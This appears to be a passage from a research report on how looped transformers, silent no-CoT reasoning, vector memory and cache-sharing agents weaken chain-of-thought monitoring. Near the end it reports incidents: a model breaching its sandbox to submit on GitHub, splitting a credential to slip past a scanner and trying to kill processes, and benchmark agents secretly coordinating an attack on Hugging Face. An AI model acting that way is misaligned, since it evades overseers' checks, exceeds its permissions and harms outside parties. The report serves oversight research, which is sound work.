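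The remaining obstacles are mostly the cost and method of training, and the 2026 designs address them. A developer could also use a vector-reasoning model without releasing it. Sheffield and colleagues worry that ordinary models trained on text from such a model might pick up skills they couldn't have learned under observation, such as hiding messages in their written reasoning. They recommend that companies disclose this kind of training, because calculating the released model's depth would not reveal it.

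## Running the same layers several times

A developer can also lengthen a model's hidden reasoning without replacing any of its words with vectors. A looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth model, runs some of its layers several times before writing each token. Wang and colleagues mention speculation that OpenAI's Astra uses this design.

A looped model has up to three parts. Input layers turn the token into a vector, a block of layers then runs r times, and output layers turn the result into probabilities for the next token. With P input layers, R layers in the block and C output layers, the number of layers a token passes through is

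depth = P + rR + C

Suppose a model has four layers, and layers 2 and 3 form a block that runs three times. Each token passes through layers 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3 and 4, so the model has a depth of 1 + 3 × 2 + 1 = 8 but stores weights for only four layers.

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built a looped model called Huginn with 3.5 billion parameters. It has two input layers, a repeated block of four layers and two output layers, so running the block 32 times gives a depth of 132 layers. The first repetition starts from a random state, and each later one starts from the state the previous one produced. Every repetition also receives the input layers' vector for the token, which keeps the process tied to the text. The number of repetitions varied randomly around an average of 32 during training, so the finished model can run with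 more or fewer.

*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the Ouro models, which repeat the whole stack of layers, so P and C are zero. The two models have 24 and 48 layers and run them four times, for depths of 96 and 192. They can also stop early. After each repetition, a small component called an exit gate estimates the probability of stopping there, and the model stops once the cumulative probability reaches a threshold. If the gate gives 0.2 after the first repetition and 0.5 after the second, the cumulative probability is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, so a model with a threshold of 0.5 stops after two. Depth therefore varies from token to token, and an overseer who wants an upper bound on it has to use the largest r the system allows.

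### What looping gains

Looping reduces the number of parameters, which saves memory. Huginn's repeated block has about 1.5 billion parameters and the rest of the model has about 2 billion. Building the 32 repetitions as separate layers would take 48 billion parameters, bringing the total to about 50 billion.

Repeating layers takes as much computation as running new layers of the same size. *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (2026) reports that Ouro's computation per token grows roughly in proportion to the number of repetitions. After reinforcement learning, the larger Ouro model solved 26.7% of the problems in a 2026 maths competition, while an ordinary model with 4 billion parameters solved 3.33%. Ouro used more computation per token, and the two models were trained with different reinforcement learning methods, so the difference can't be attributed to repetition alone.

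Geiping and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by training a twin of Huginn that ran the block only once. After both had trained on 180 billion tokens, Huginn solved 9.0% of a set of school maths problems, about five times the twin's 1.8%. On SciQ, a set of science questions that mostly require recall, Huginn scored 80.6%, only about 1.1 times the twin's 73.2%. The twin had the same number of parameters but used far less computation, so the comparison shows that repetitions help, but not that they work as well as the same number of separate layers.

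Ouro shows a similar split between reasoning and recall. Zhu and colleagues found that looped and ordinary models both store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, but looped models are better at combining facts. They report that their models, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, match ordinary models of 4 and 8 billion on most benchmarks. One exception is the 2025 maths competition, where the larger Ouro model solved 50.3% of problems on a single attempt and Qwen3-8B solved 66.7%.

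The gains flatten at a point that depends on the task. Huginn's score on SciQ rose from 84.8% at four repetitions to 93.6% at 16, then stayed there at 32. On a harder set of science questions, Huginn stopped improving after 8 to 12 repetitions when the prompt contained only the question, after about 20 with one worked example, and after 32 with 25 to 50 examples. Having more material to reason about seems to make additional repetitions useful.

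Models that repeat their layers many times are also hard to train. In Geiping and colleagues' first large run, the vectors for different tokens became almost identical. In the second run, the model learned to ignore the state from the previous repetition, so 32 repetitions worked no better than one. Zhu and colleagues started with eight repetitions and cut them to four after training became unstable. A more recent looped model, Nanbeige4.2-3B, uses only two.

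### Looped models and deeper models

A looped model that runs 32 layers twice and a model with 64 separate layers can both take up to 64 dependent steps before writing a token, so some researchers think they pose the same monitoring problem. If anything, the 64-layer model has more room for hidden reasoning. It would reproduce the looped model exactly if its second 32 layers had the same weights as its first 32, but the looped model can't reproduce a model whose 64 layers all differ. On this view, overseers should watch a model's total depth, regardless of how the developer achieved it.

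However, what a model learns to compute may differ from what it could compute. Geiping and colleagues hoped that a model with few parameters and a lot of computation would learn general methods of solving problems instead of memorising answers. Zhu and colleagues found that looping helped most on problems that require several facts in sequence, which is the kind of reasoning an overseer would want to see written out. At equal depth, a looped model might therefore learn to do more of this reasoning without writing it out, but the published comparisons mostly match models by parameters and don't establish whether it does.

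The main reply to the equal-depth argument is that a looped model is easier to deepen after training. A finished 64-layer model can't become a useful 128-layer one without further training, which the extra layers make slower and more expensive. In a looped model, r is a setting, so a developer could train with few repetitions, which is cheaper, and raise r later with little or no further training. Geiping and colleagues ran Huginn with 64 repetitions, twice its training average, which increased its depth from 132 layers to 260. The limit on hidden reasoning would normally count as a structural affordance, one that people can check from the design, but here an operator can change it without changing the weights. An overseer therefore needs to know the highest r the developer will use and whether anyone tested the model at that setting.

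How much this matters depends on whether the extra repetitions are worth running. When Wang and colleagues raised Ouro's repetitions from four to eight, its average success on questions without hints rose only from 34.7% to 36.7% in the larger model and from 27.0% to 28.1% in the smaller one. Eight repetitions take about twice as much computation per token, so a developer with a fixed amount of computation might do better to let the model write more. Further training with eight repetitions could change that result. For now, these small gains are more reassuring than the equal-depth argument, which leaves open how deep future models will be.

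### When a shared cache removes the limit

The depth formula counts the layers for one token. That count also limits the hidden chain over a whole text if each repetition has its own entries in the KV cache. In that case, the third repetition on a new token reads only what the third repetition on earlier tokens stored, so no information passes from a later repetition to an earlier one. A September 2026 objection is that some looped models don't store their caches this way.

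Keeping every repetition's keys and values takes a lot of memory, so Geiping and colleagues also ran Huginn with a fixed number of cache slots, k, for each token. The repetitions use the slots in turn.

Take a smaller case with four repetitions, two slots and three tokens, A, B and C:

1. The model runs four repetitions on A. The third overwrites the first in one slot, and the fourth overwrites the second in the other.
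2. B's first repetition looks in the first slot and finds what A's third repetition stored, which already draws on two complete repetitions. B's own four bring the chain to six.
3. C's first repetition reads what B's third stored. That draws on two repetitions from A and two from B, so C's own four bring the chain to eight.

With separate cache entries, the chain would be four repetitions long for all three tokens. With shared slots, it grows by two for every new token. In general, if r is a multiple of k, the longest chain after n tokens is

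r + (n − 1)(r − k) repetitions

For Huginn with 32 repetitions and 16 slots, this gives a chain of 16,016 repetitions after 1,000 tokens, or about 64,000 layers instead of 132. The model still has to write the 1,000 tokens to get a chain this long, but they could be filler.

Geiping and colleagues describe two other shortcuts that can have the same effect. In the first, when a token stops early and has no cache entries for its later repetitions, the model reads the token's deepest available state instead. This is harmless if it only fills gaps, because a late repetition then reads an earlier one, but the chain grows if early repetitions also read the deepest states. The second shortcut starts each token from the previous token's final state instead of from random numbers, which saves one or two repetitions on average but links the tokens directly.

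| What a new token reads from earlier tokens | Does the hidden chain grow with the text? |
|---|---|
| The same repetition's own cache entry | No |
| Cache slots that several repetitions share | Yes |
| The deepest state, only where an entry is missing | No |
| The deepest state, at every repetition | Yes |
| The previous token's final state, as a starting point | Yes |

The path is available only when the model finishes one token before starting the next, as it does when writing. No public evidence shows that Huginn uses it to reason. Geiping and colleagues turned on cache sharing after training, so the model had no chance to learn to use it, and its score on a conversation benchmark didn't fall even with only four slots. A model trained with a shared cache might learn to use the path, but exact training would have to process tokens in order, which also slows continuous-thought models.

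Overseers therefore need to know how a looped model stores its cache as well as how many repetitions it runs. Sheffield and colleagues designed their version of opaque serial depth to separate current architectures, even much larger ones, from those that can keep working on unreadable states throughout a long text. Cache sharing can move a looped model with a modest r from the first group to the second, more worrying one, even if its layers and r stay the same.

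### Monitorability at four, six and eight repetitions

In October 2026, Wang and colleagues compared the Ouro models at different numbers of repetitions, using eight sets of 50 to 192 questions each. In five sets, the user offered a guess that was correct. In the other three, the prompt added a fact that should affect the answer, such as a preference of the user's. A language model then judged whether the Ouro model's reasoning showed that it had relied on the guess or the added fact.

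The researchers asked each question in three ways: normally, with an instruction to conceal the added information, and with a warning that a monitor would flag any mention of it. They scored only questions where the information improved the model's success at all three settings. The table gives monitorability scores (adjusted true positive rates, in per cent) for cases where the model was told to conceal the information and the monitor saw only the chain of thought.

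| Task | Smaller model, r = 4 | r = 6 | r = 8 | Larger model, r = 4 | r = 6 | r = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9 | 65.2 | 41.8 | 73.6 | 79.3 | 57.9 |
| Science | 40.8 | 33.3 | 23.6 | 52.2 | 55.9 | 43.8 |
| Engineering | 54.4 | 47.6 | 43.6 | 47.1 | 50.8 | 43.1 |
| Health | 39.4 | 54.7 | 59.3 | 39.3 | 38.0 | 32.9 |
| Average of all eight | 63.4 | 62.0 | 57.5 | 64.3 | 65.5 | 59.6 |

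On logic, science and engineering, the smaller model's scores fell at each step, while the larger model's rose at six repetitions before falling at eight. The smaller model's score on health questions rose by 20 points. Across all eight tasks, the average fell by about 5 or 6 points, so the large drop on logic isn't typical. With normal prompts, the averages barely changed, but science scores fell by about 16 points in both models, which suggests that scores can fall even without an instruction to hide.

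Shorter reasoning and changes in the share of problems solved don't seem to explain the losses. Neither was significantly correlated with the change in monitorability across 32 comparisons, though a sample that small could miss a moderate effect. Individual transcripts show one possible explanation. On a logic puzzle, the model's reasoning openly aimed at the user's guess with fewer repetitions. At six repetitions, the model used the guess to check its work, and at eight it gave the same answer without mentioning the guess. The transcripts can't show whether the model was hiding its reliance on the guess at eight repetitions or needed it less.

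Scores sometimes fell much more for monitors that saw only the final answer. On the preference questions with normal prompts, their score for the smaller model fell from 46.2% to 2.6%. In some examples, the answer had shrunk to a single letter while the reasoning still discussed the user's preference. In these cases, more repetitions made the written reasoning more valuable to the monitor, because the answer contained so little information.

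The study also offers some evidence on the equal-depth question. Nanbeige4.2-3B runs its 22 layers twice, for a depth of 44. With normal prompts it averaged 81.4%, while two ordinary models with 40 and 47 layers averaged 73.4% and 76.9%. When all three were told to conceal the information, it scored 78.8% and the other two scored 79.3% and 75.4%. This fits the view that looping itself doesn't harm monitorability, but the three models also differ in size and training. In the title of a September 2026 forum post cited by Wang and colleagues, Nick Kuhn and two co-authors claim the opposite for one setting, that deep recurrent models are less robustly monitorable than normal ones.

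The results on adding repetitions come from one family of small models, because the researchers knew of no other open looped model that could reason well at different settings. Eight repetitions is also a modest test, since Ouro had used eight for the first 3 trillion tokens of its training, before the number was cut to four. A model that ran dozens of repetitions effectively could behave quite differently.

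Changing r may also affect the model's values. Zhu and colleagues report that Ouro gives fewer harmful responses to a set of dangerous requests as the number of repetitions rises, even beyond the number used in training. If this holds more widely, extra repetitions could make misconduct both less likely and harder to catch. But refusing dangerous requests is different from being open about what influenced an answer, so getting better at one can't simply make up for getting worse at the other.

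### Reading the state after each repetition

Looping could also make a model's internal states easier to interpret. Ouro learns to predict the next token after every repetition, and Huginn learns to give a sensible answer after a varying number of them. Their intermediate states therefore have to stay close to something the output layers can turn into words, while the middle layers of an ordinary deep model have no such requirement. A developer could log the token that a looped model would have written after each repetition and show a monitor where that token changed.

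The number of repetitions a token needs is another possible signal. When Geiping and colleagues gave Huginn an unsafe question, its state took especially long to settle at the key part of the question. Huginn can also use cache entries from different repetitions without extra training, which suggests that its states share a format and that one interpretability tool might work on all of them. Zhu and colleagues claim that Ouro's successive states match its final answers better than a written chain of thought does, and they take this as a sign of greater faithfulness.

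These readings are still much less informative than a chain of thought. Each repetition yields one predicted token, not a sentence explaining why the prediction changed. The model also doesn't have to pass its reasoning through that token, as it does when it writes. Huginn's state has 5,280 numbers for each token, so it can hold a good prediction of the next word and much other information.

A tool that reads these states can also seem to work without detecting anything about the reasoning. Fatima, in *When Depth Adds Nothing*, trained a tiny looped model by reinforcement learning on a task whose input sometimes leaked information about the reward. Linear probes then achieved an AUC of 1.0 at every repetition. But probes on the model before reinforcement learning did equally well, as did probes that saw only the input, and just checking whether the leak was present scored 0.99. The probes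 could have been detecting the leak in the input rather than anything the model computed in its loop.

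## Doing more reasoning before any text is written

A model's hidden reasoning can also grow without loops or vector channels. A model that once had to write out its reasoning to solve a problem may, as it improves, learn to solve it in a single forward pass. A monitor then has less reasoning to read, even if the model's goals and architecture stay the same.

### A question that chains two facts

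Suppose a user asks what year the author of *Middlemarch* was born. The model has to identify the author as George Eliot, then retrieve her birth year, 1819. Its layers run in a fixed order, so it can answer immediately only if it identifies Eliot before it reaches the layers that store her birth year. If a 30-layer model identifies her at layer 20 but stores the year at layer 12, it has to guess, because it has already passed layer 12. If it writes "George Eliot" before answering, the name enters at the bottom layer as new input, and the model can retrieve the year on the next pass. A monitor can then read the intermediate step.

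Better pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, might teach the model to identify the author by layer 8. A 40-layer model might store the birth year a second time, at layer 35. Distillation, which trains one model to imitate another's outputs, could also remove the written step. If developers train the model only on another model's final answers, it has to learn to produce "1819" without the intermediate text. It might memorise the answer to the whole question instead of working through two steps. Testers who want to measure hidden reasoning therefore need combinations of facts that are unlikely to appear in training text.

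Of these changes, only the additional layers increase opaque serial depth. Sheffield and colleagues present opaque serial depth as a complement to measurements of no-CoT capability.

### Measuring unwritten reasoning in minutes

Researchers often express no-CoT capability as a 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. They fit a curve to its successes and failures, which can be written as

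success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^a)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon and a sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

In December 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated Claude Opus 4.5's no-CoT horizon on mathematics at about 3.5 minutes. *Think Fast* (Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues, June 2026) covers a wider range of tasks and finds that no-CoT horizons have doubled about once a year. Most of its benchmarks require a single-token answer, which the model must produce in one forward pass. The others require a longer answer, such as a program, with no reasoning beforehand. On the single-token tasks, GPT-5.5 had a horizon of 3 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 50 seconds to 62 minutes.

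The forum post *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* tests Astra on 37 of these benchmarks. The table compares some of Astra's percentage scores with GPT-5.5's. The last row gives the share of sabotage that each model caught when false alarms were limited to 1.5% of honest cases.

| Task, without written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Competition maths | 39 | 77 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 64 | 89 |
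| Chains of lookups | 63 | 100 |
| ARC-AGI-1 (abstract puzzles) | 28 | 92 |
| Predicting the results of software tests | 54 | 98 |
| Sudoku | 25 | 31 |
| KenKen (arithmetic grid puzzles) | 3 | 15 |
| Spotting sabotage from an agent's actions | 56 | 54 |

Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks and gained 19.5 percentage points on average. It followed chains of up to ten lookups without error, many more steps than the *Middlemarch* question requires.

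Astra's horizon is much harder to determine. It scored at least 98% on ten benchmarks, so the results contain few failures on long tasks. The fitted curve gave a 50% horizon of h = 2.5 hours and an exponent of a = 0.276, which means that success falls very slowly as tasks get longer. Astra succeeds 80% of the time when (t/h)^0.276 = 0.25, which gives t = h/152, or about one minute. Because the two horizons are so far apart, the 50% horizon is not very informative by itself.

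The researchers therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail them all. This lowered the horizon to about 19 minutes, with an interval from 8 minutes to an hour. Removing the benchmarks with near-perfect scores gave about 9 minutes instead. Their best guess is 15 to 40 minutes, which agrees with the UK AI Security Institute's estimate of half an hour for maths alone. One commenter objects that Astra might well succeed on half of all tasks lasting two to four hours. On this view, the data support only a rough lower limit of 8 minutes, if Astra has a meaningful horizon at all.

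At one doubling a year, going from 3 minutes to 19 would take more than two and a half years. According to the same post, *Think Fast* had predicted that horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 by the end of the decade. But GPT-5.5's interval includes all the main estimates for Astra, so the horizons alone don't establish a jump. The higher scores on the same benchmarks are better evidence of one.

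These scores may also understate what Astra can do. When the researchers added the numbers from 1 to 500 to the end of each prompt, its score on competition maths rose by about 12 points, although it used no reasoning tokens. The numbers carry no information about the problem and can't lengthen the chain of dependent steps, but they give the model more positions at which to work in parallel. But on a test of strategic scheming, adding just ten numbers lowered Astra's score by 14 points.

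### Why horizons on different tasks don't compare

Astra's horizon ranged from 15 seconds for KenKen to 2.6 hours for spotting sabotage across the 16 benchmarks that each gave a usable figure, and half the figures were below 3 minutes. A suite with more puzzles would therefore make the same model look much weaker. Human working time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. A person may need hours to read an agent's log, while a transformer processes all the log's tokens in parallel, so a long horizon on that task doesn't imply that the model can silently do hours of step-by-step planning.

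Opus 4.5's horizon of 3.5 minutes and GPT-5.5's of 3 minutes don't show that the two models are about equal, because one figure comes from maths and the other from a mixture of tasks. Opus 4.5 is better compared with Astra, which has a horizon of about 24 minutes on a set of competition problems that apparently comes from Greenblatt's work, though differences in prompting or curve fitting could still affect the gap.

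Comparisons with ordinary time horizons are even less reliable. Those horizons often come from software tasks in which a model can write out its reasoning, run code and correct its mistakes. Dividing a no-CoT horizon in maths by a software horizon of several hours would not give the fraction of the model's reasoning that is hidden, because the two horizons differ in their tasks as well as in whether the model can write out its reasoning.

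### Perplexity and no-CoT capability

Developers track progress in pretraining by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. If the model gives probability p to the token that comes next, its loss on that token is −log p. The average loss is the log-perplexity, and a lower value means better predictions. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives log-perplexities on the company's own code of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model that produced new results in mathematics. If these use natural logarithms, the models gave the correct token a geometric mean probability of 37%, 40% and 47%.

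In November 2026, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that lower perplexity in the base model (the model after pretraining) and some architectural changes improve no-CoT reasoning, which is reasoning the model does without writing it out. The study covered changes in training from GPT-5 to Astra, according to Inc. Russia. The researchers call no-CoT capability an imperfect proxy for monitorability. They also studied CoT controllability, which reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase. From the two together, they conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

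A plausible reason for the link is that pretraining allows the model only one forward pass per token, however much reasoning that token requires, and human writers often skip steps. An essay might mention the author of *Middlemarch* and give her year of birth without naming her. A model that can work out both who she is and when she was born in one pass will predict the year better, so training to lower perplexity directly rewards silent reasoning. Pachocki notes that chain-of-thought reasoning, by contrast, greatly increases capability without lowering perplexity. Perplexity is therefore close to a no-CoT measure itself, though it averages over many tokens that need hardly any reasoning.

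draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, compiles evidence that base models' perplexities correlate strongly with the no-CoT capabilities of the finished models. The post concludes that lower perplexity consistently leads to more unwritten reasoning, and calls on all frontier developers to publish the relationship for their own models. The correlation is weaker evidence than this conclusion suggests, because most measures of AI models improve over time and would correlate anyway. thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, raises the same doubt about whether lower perplexity caused OpenAI's results in mathematics.

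OpenAI's published perplexity values only partly fit the proposed link. As thezvi points out, perplexity changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved steeply from GPT-5.3 onwards. Astra's higher no-CoT scores fit the steep period. The flat period is harder to reconcile with horizons that double every year, though OpenAI's models may not have followed the overall trend. A change in how OpenAI divides text into tokens, introduced with GPT-4o, may also explain part of the flat period. If the new tokens are longer, each is harder to predict, which would hide some of the progress.

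Comparing models with the same perplexity would be a better test. Microsoft reports a log-perplexity of 0.819 for MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's evaluation set, using the same tokens, and says this is close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. If the finished models differed widely in what they could do without writing out their reasoning, something other than perplexity would have to explain the difference.

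draganover gives looping, which Astra reportedly uses, as an example of an architecture that can raise no-CoT capability further. Looping has improved reasoning more than recall, and perplexity depends on both, so a looped model might reason better without a chain of thought than you would expect from its perplexity. OpenAI says Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, so if looping contributed to Astra's scores, it did so without making the hidden chain much longer.

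### A loss of oversight or a gain in capability?

With better pretraining, the loss of oversight is hard to separate from the gain in capability. A developer who adopts vector reasoning could in principle have built an equally capable model that reasons in words. But when a model learns to answer the *Middlemarch* question in one pass, the new skill itself removes the written step. Extra computing power can have the same effect, although it doesn't count as an algorithmic change. Pachocki attributes the steep improvement of 2026 mostly to long-term investment in research and computing, without separating the two. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* had already named continued scaling as a possible threat to monitorability.

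Researchers can still compare models at equal capability if they match them by their performance with written reasoning. Suppose a large, well-pretrained model and a smaller one both solve 70% of a set of tasks when they can write out their reasoning. Without writing, the large model solves 50% and the small one 20%. The large model needs text for 20 percentage points of its performance and the small one for 50, so how well humans can oversee them differs even if their values and overall ability are the same.

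The share of a model's work that requires writing can also be falsely reassuring, because the risk of it secretly planning sabotage depends more on the absolute amount of reasoning it can do silently. Suppose that, on the same kinds of task, a model can do 3 minutes' worth of work silently and an hour's worth with writing, while its successor can do 30 minutes' worth silently and 20 hours' worth with writing. The silent share falls from 5% to 2.5%, so the successor seems to depend more on text. But a particular act of sabotage doesn't take more planning just because the model can do longer tasks. If the plan takes 10 minutes of thought, only the successor can make it without writing anything down.

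Readers of the Astra estimate disagreed about how much silent reasoning would be dangerous. One argued that four minutes would let a model consider whether to escape and choose harmless-looking ways to investigate, and that it could do this repeatedly during a long task. Another thought that, at a moderately competent company, 15 to 60 minutes would not be enough for a model to plan far ahead, evade good monitors or copy itself out of the company's control. The transformer's architecture gives some support to the second view, because a model can't combine ten separate periods of silent reasoning into one ten times as long unless it writes down its results in between.

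### What still has to be written

A model still needs to write out its reasoning for tasks beyond its silent ability, even as that ability grows. Astra failed most of the Sudoku and KenKen puzzles when it couldn't write. Its 80% horizon was one to two minutes under every version of the pooled estimate, and a model that wanted to avoid detection might need that kind of reliability, since one mistake could expose it. Overseers may also learn the most from the hardest tasks, because *Monitoring Monitorability* finds that longer chains of thought are typically easier to monitor.

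OpenAI reports in Astra's system card that it has seen no evidence of the model hiding reasoning in ordinary, seemingly unrelated text. The company infers that the risk of evasion may be mostly limited to tasks that need less reasoning. Further progress in pretraining would probably widen that range of tasks. Pachocki expects models with a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7 to have new capabilities he can't predict and to further weaken the main methods now used to audit alignment.

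## Long context, stored memory and communication between agents

When a model has to write down its intermediate results, overseers get a record of them. That record becomes harder to use when a task lasts for days or involves many agents. Longer contexts and runs spread the evidence over more text than people can read. A model can also carry information from one task to the next in stored vectors or changed weights, and agents can exchange parts of their KV caches instead of messages.

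### Long runs

A model's context is the text it can use at once. With a longer context, or a good way of storing its earlier work, an agent can work on one problem for days. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that was built for such runs and disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim in geometry. OpenAI doesn't explain how the model keeps track of so much work.

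The model was also more persistent than its predecessors, which usually stopped when they reached the limits of their sandbox (the closed environment an agent runs in). In one test, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, but the benchmark's public instructions called for a submission on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, then submitted its results on GitHub.

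Overseers can miss misconduct during a long run if they check each action separately. In another of OpenAI's cases, a scanner blocked the model after detecting a credential in its code. The model then split the credential into two pieces that were rejoined when the program ran, so the scanner did not detect it. The model's reasoning and its messages to the user described this workaround, but the scanner checked only for credentials.

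Suppose the two pieces appear 850,000 tokens apart. A monitor that reads the run in separate blocks of 100,000 tokens never has both in context at once, however well it understands each block. A monitor with a million-token context can read them together, so the advance that makes long runs possible can also help overseers follow them.

OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that follows the whole run and can pause a session and ask the user to examine it. To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of internal tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. It published no detection rates, and the model didn't always repeat its misconduct in the replay, so the size of the improvement is unclear. The severity ratings may depend partly on luck.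 In one missed case, the model tried to kill every process it had permission to kill, and the command failed only because it timed out.

Long runs can affect a model's behavior as well as human oversight of it. OpenAI found that its models remembered instructions less well on long runs, and that training them to remember kept the new model aligned for longer. A model that forgets a prohibition may break it even though its goals haven't changed, so a longer run can raise p, the chance of misconduct, and lower d.

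### Memory in notes and in vectors

A developer can let an agent keep text notes between tasks. Suppose a customer-service agent concludes from one bad week that refund requests from a certain town are usually fraudulent. If it writes this in a note, a reviewer can read and delete the note. If it stores the conclusion only in vectors, the reviewer may notice that it refuses more requests from that town but find no sentence that explains why.

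*Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes a vector memory shared by four agents, all copies of the same model. Each of the first three agents reads its input, reasons in vectors for a fixed number of steps and passes on everything in its KV cache. The memory after agent i is

Mᵢ = Mᵢ₋₁ ⊕ (cache from reading) ⊕ (cache from reasoning)

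where ⊕ means joining the caches end to end. An overseer can look up the text that produced the reading part. The reasoning part has no original text, and after three agents the memory contains three stretches of it. The agents use this memory within one task, but a developer could save the cache and load it at the start of the next. The oversight problem would then last longer, because a conclusion from one task could influence another without anyone having read it.

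### Weights that change during use

A model can also store what it reads by changing its own weights. Titans, an architecture that Google researchers described at the start of 2025, has a small memory network inside a larger model. For each piece of text, the model computes a key k and a value v, and the memory network M learns to produce v when given k. In simplified form, the update to its weights W is

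W ← (1 − α)W − θ∇‖M(k) − v‖²

The last term changes the weights to reduce the error. Surprising text produces a larger error and usually a larger change. The number θ sets how fast the network learns, and α sets how fast it forgets. Google reported that Titans could handle contexts of more than two million tokens and retrieve facts from them more accurately than the comparison models. Google's later work on nested learning extends the idea to groups of weights that update at different speeds. The main results of both projects concern prediction, reasoning and recall, not oversight.

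If a developer resets the memory network after every document, each user starts with the model that the developer tested. If the changes persist, testing has the same problems as it did with the imagined coding assistant. Each update starts from weights that earlier updates have changed, so two copies that read the same documents in a different order could end up with different weights. A full list of what the model has read would therefore not be enough to reconstruct its state.

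### Caches in place of messages

Agents that work together usually write to one another. Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, let one model pass information to another without writing a message. Two models, a Sharer and a Receiver, read the same question. A small network called a fuser then combines their cache entries at matching layers:

fused entry = Receiver's entry + F(Receiver's entry, Sharer's entry)

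At each layer, a gate determines whether to add the second term. The Receiver answers from the fused cache. Only the fuser needs training, because the weights of both models stay fixed.

In one pair of models with about half a billion parameters each, the Receiver scored 35.5% on a test of general knowledge when working alone, 41.0% when the Sharer wrote it a message, and 42.9% when the models fused their caches. Writing the message took about 1.3 seconds, while fusing the caches took 0.09 seconds. Across three Sharers and four tests, fusion scored 3.1 to 5.4 percentage points higher than text on average.

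With fused caches, an overseer loses the written message, which in this pairing was about 80 tokens long and contained the Sharer's analysis of the question. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the Sharer sometimes misunderstands the question and leads the Receiver to a wrong answer. An overseer could look for that mistake in a written message, but sees only the Receiver's answer when the caches are fused. The main experiments measure accuracy and speed and don't test oversight. The paper lists lower exposure of content as a possible privacy benefit, but this would also make the exchange harder to monitor.

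*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes LatentMAS, a system that also removes the text from its agents' reasoning. In one version, a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver work on a question in turn. As in Coconut, each agent feeds its last-layer vector back in as its next input, here for up to 80 steps. The first three agents each pass their cache to the next, and only the solver writes text. Unlike Coconut, LatentMAS needs no training. It uses a fixed matrix, calculated once from the model's existing weights, to convert each vector into a form the first layer can use. A developer can therefore apply the method to an ordinary open model.

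On nine benchmarks, Zou and colleagues report up to 14.6% higher accuracy, 71–84% fewer output tokens and answers about four times as fast. On a set of easy science questions, LatentMAS was 2.2 percentage points more accurate than the text version with a 4-billion-parameter model but slightly less accurate with an 8-billion-parameter one. Output fell by about three quarters with both models, and much of the missing text was presumably the notes that the first three agents would otherwise have written.

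LatentMAS also lengthens the hidden chain of reasoning, because each agent can continue from the vectors it receives. If three agents each take 80 steps through a 40-layer model, the chain can reach roughly 3 × 80 × 40 = 9,600 layers before the solver writes any text. Cache-to-Cache adds much less, since the Sharer reads the question only once. Redwood Research warns that some forms of cache sharing could allow worrying hidden communication while barely raising opaque serial depth. A developer who reported only opaque serial depth could therefore miss that the agents no longer exchange readable messages.

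Agents based on copies of one model can share caches most easily, because their caches already have the same format. *Think Before You Speak* (2026) extends sharing without a trained fuser to models of different sizes by taking a weighted average of their caches. The caches still need matching dimensions, and the experiments used only Qwen3 models, which all tokenize text the same way. *The Latent Space* (2026), a survey of the field, describes communication between unlike models as an ability researchers are developing.

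These papers mainly report gains in accuracy and efficiency. To test the effect on oversight directly, researchers could give the same team of agents a chance to misbehave, once with written messages and once with shared caches, and compare how often a monitor caught them. Probes might recover some of the lost oversight, but they would need labelled examples, as they do for vector reasoning.

### What readable messages revealed at Hugging Face

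An incident in July 2026 shows how much investigators can learn when agents communicate and reason in text. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark in which an estimated 30–40% of the tasks are impossible to complete as intended. Agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other found a way to leave messages in a shared software store. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

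Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed the events from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw chains of thought. To check how complete the transcripts were, they had an AI agent search for the action that wrote each of 100 randomly sampled messages. It found the exact action for 93 and a likely author for six more.

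The messages showed how the agents divided up the work, and the reasoning helped to explain why they did it. An AI analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour found that about 60 mainly wanted to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked, while about 30 mainly wanted solutions or other agents' records. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels closely. An observer who saw only the break-in might have concluded that the agents wanted to steal answers. The reasoning also showed that agents often knew the attack was outside their task. Only three to six considered alerting a human, and none did.

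The agents also used the message board as a memory. One left its notes for a successor with more time, and others stored backups there in case their environments reset. Because these were ordinary files split into encoded pieces, the investigators could put many back together. They identified 5,855 files and decoded 4,489, though they examined far fewer. Even the plain messages were hard to understand without context, because the agents wrote in a dense shorthand.

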